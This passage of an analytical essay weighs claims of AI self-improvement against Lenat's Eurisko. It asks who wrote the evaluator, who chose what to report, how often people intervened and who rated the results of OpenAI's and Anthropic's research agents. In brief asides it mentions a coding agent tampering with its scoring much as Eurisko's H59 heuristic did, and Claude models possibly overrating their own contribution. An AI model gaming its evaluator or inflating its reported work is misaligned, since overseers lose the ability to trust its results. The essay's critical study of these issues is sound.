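Another reader proposed treating people and their computers as one system, which has been improving itself for a long time. Programmers use text editors to write better text editors, and engineers use computers to design better computers. On this view, a person's involvement is no reason for suspicion, and Eurisko succeeded at enhancing people's mental capabilities, which Lenat had described in 1977 as a goal of such research.

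The human contribution doesn't make the results worthless. A company that wants faster research has no reason to care whether its software could manage alone, and people notice faults that a system's own score rewards, as Lenat did with H59. But the results don't support a claim of autonomous self-improvement, because the combined system improves no faster than its human part allows.

Human evaluation would also be much less of a problem if people recorded it. Lenat could have saved a copy of Eurisko before each review and logged every rule he deleted, with his reason. A reviewer today could also have the system secretly keep some rules at random, such as 100 out of every 1,000 marked for deletion. If several of those rules led to better designs, the reviewer was holding the system back, and if none led to anything, the reviewer was saving time. This would measure the value of individual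 deletions during normal work, without the full set of comparison runs that a complete ablation needs.

With such a log, researchers could also replace the reviewer with a program, one kind of decision at a time. They could begin with deletions that have a definite justification, such as removing a Traveller heuristic that breaks a rule of the game, and leave matters of taste until later. The program would predict the reviewer's decisions of each kind before it took them over.

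However, agreement between the program and the person is a poor measure of whether the program is ready. If the person keeps 10 rules out of 100, a program that deletes every rule agrees with the person 90 percent of the time but is useless. A program that imitates the person could also learn the person's mistakes. The better test is whether the system's results stay as good after the program replaces the person, according to a measure the system can't alter.

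There is some evidence that models can take over judgments of this kind. The news site gentic.news reports that Anthropic compared models' and people's choices of the next step in a research session. The best model's choice was better than the person's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. People were still better at choosing which problems matter and recognizing dead ends. The comparison also needed some way to decide which step was better, so it doesn't remove the need for an evaluator.

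The four questions that make Eurisko hard to assess can also help in assessing recent claims of autonomous self-improvement: who wrote the evaluator, who chose what to report, how often people intervened, and who rated the result.

### Who wrote the evaluator?

In the main experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding system whose tampering resembled H59's, people had written the software repair tasks and the tests used to score them. Every version of the agent faced the same kind of scoring, so nobody had to read the new code each morning and decide what to keep.

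Its gains are therefore better evidence of autonomous improvement than the Traveller wins are. Progress was slower when the original agent made all the edits, which suggests that later versions had also become better at finding improvements. But people had chosen software repair as the measure of success. The researchers assumed that an agent that gets better at repairing other programs also gets better at changing its own code. That is plausible for a coding agent but wouldn't hold for a program that designs fleets.

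Fixed tests are easiest to write when somebody already knows the answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models went from about 20 percent success in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later. This work is easy to score against the published results, but a new research idea has no such results to compare it with. Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

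### Who chose what to report?

Outsiders have to rely on the companies for that. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, describes the available information as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases. A company can publish only the measures that went well, much as Lenat printed nine of 43 tasks from AM's run.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), one of the more detailed releases, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment.

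OpenAI discloses some of its selection. Its success rates and charts leave out tasks whose outcome it couldn't determine. If, for example, 60 of 100 tasks had a clear outcome and 45 of those succeeded, the reported rate would be 75 percent, but the rate for all 100 tasks could be anything from 45 to 85 percent. OpenAI doesn't give the number of uncertain cases, so readers can't calculate this range.

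Excluding these cases is reasonable because guessing at their outcomes would add errors. But tasks with clear outcomes are probably also the easiest to evaluate automatically, so the reported rates may be least informative about the open-ended work that depends most on human judgment.

### How often did people step in?

OpenAI also reports that, over the previous six months, its researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of those tasks might have succeeded without help, so the figure doesn't measure how well the agents would do alone.

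A count of interventions is also a poor measure of their importance. One researcher may have typed "yes, continue", while another may have spotted an error that would have ruined the result. Lenat's reviews raise the same problem, since a morning when he deleted one rule could have mattered more than one when he deleted twenty. It would help to know what each intervention changed and how long it took. Still, OpenAI's figure gives more information than Lenat ever published about his reviews.

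The amount of work agents do is a separate question from how much they depend on human judgment. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets this as a measure of how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eurisko ran for 1,300 hours on the Traveller task, which must have been far longer than Lenat spent reviewing it, and he still claimed most of the credit.

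Each OpenAI researcher also ran more experiments, but the company notes that its computing power had grown too, so the agents may not have caused all of the increase. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

By OpenAI's description, its agents help produce better systems while people do much of the evaluation. The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. A count of human interventions in such a system's work would have to include decisions about which questions to drop, because those decisions are where a person could most easily supply the judgment the system lacks.

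### Who rated the result?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no person in the loop. At AL3, people direct the AI closely. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint, Claude had reached AL4 for 26 percent of the work by August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

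The index measures how people and AI divide the work, not whether the work was good or whether Claude is getting better at improving its successors. A company could reach a high score by handing many routine tasks to AI while its staff kept every important decision. At AL4 a person still supervises, so even a score of 100 percent at that level would not show autonomous self-improvement.

Anthropic built the index from internal records, such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work, so Claude models helped measure Claude's contribution. They might overrate it, for instance by treating a person's brief instruction as unimportant when it contained the main idea. They might also underrate it when only the person who reported the result appears in the records. Business Today lists the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work among the difficulties that Anthropic acknowledges.

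Asking the staff instead would have its own problems. In a poll that gentic.news reports, the median estimate among 130 members of Anthropic's research staff was that one of the company's models roughly quadrupled their output. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, has questioned this kind of evidence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from similar surveys. The reviewers also think the report's argument overlooks the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it.

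According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics. The evaluators could rate a random sample of the same work records without seeing the models' ratings, and ask the people involved who had the idea, who noticed the mistakes and who decided the result was good enough.
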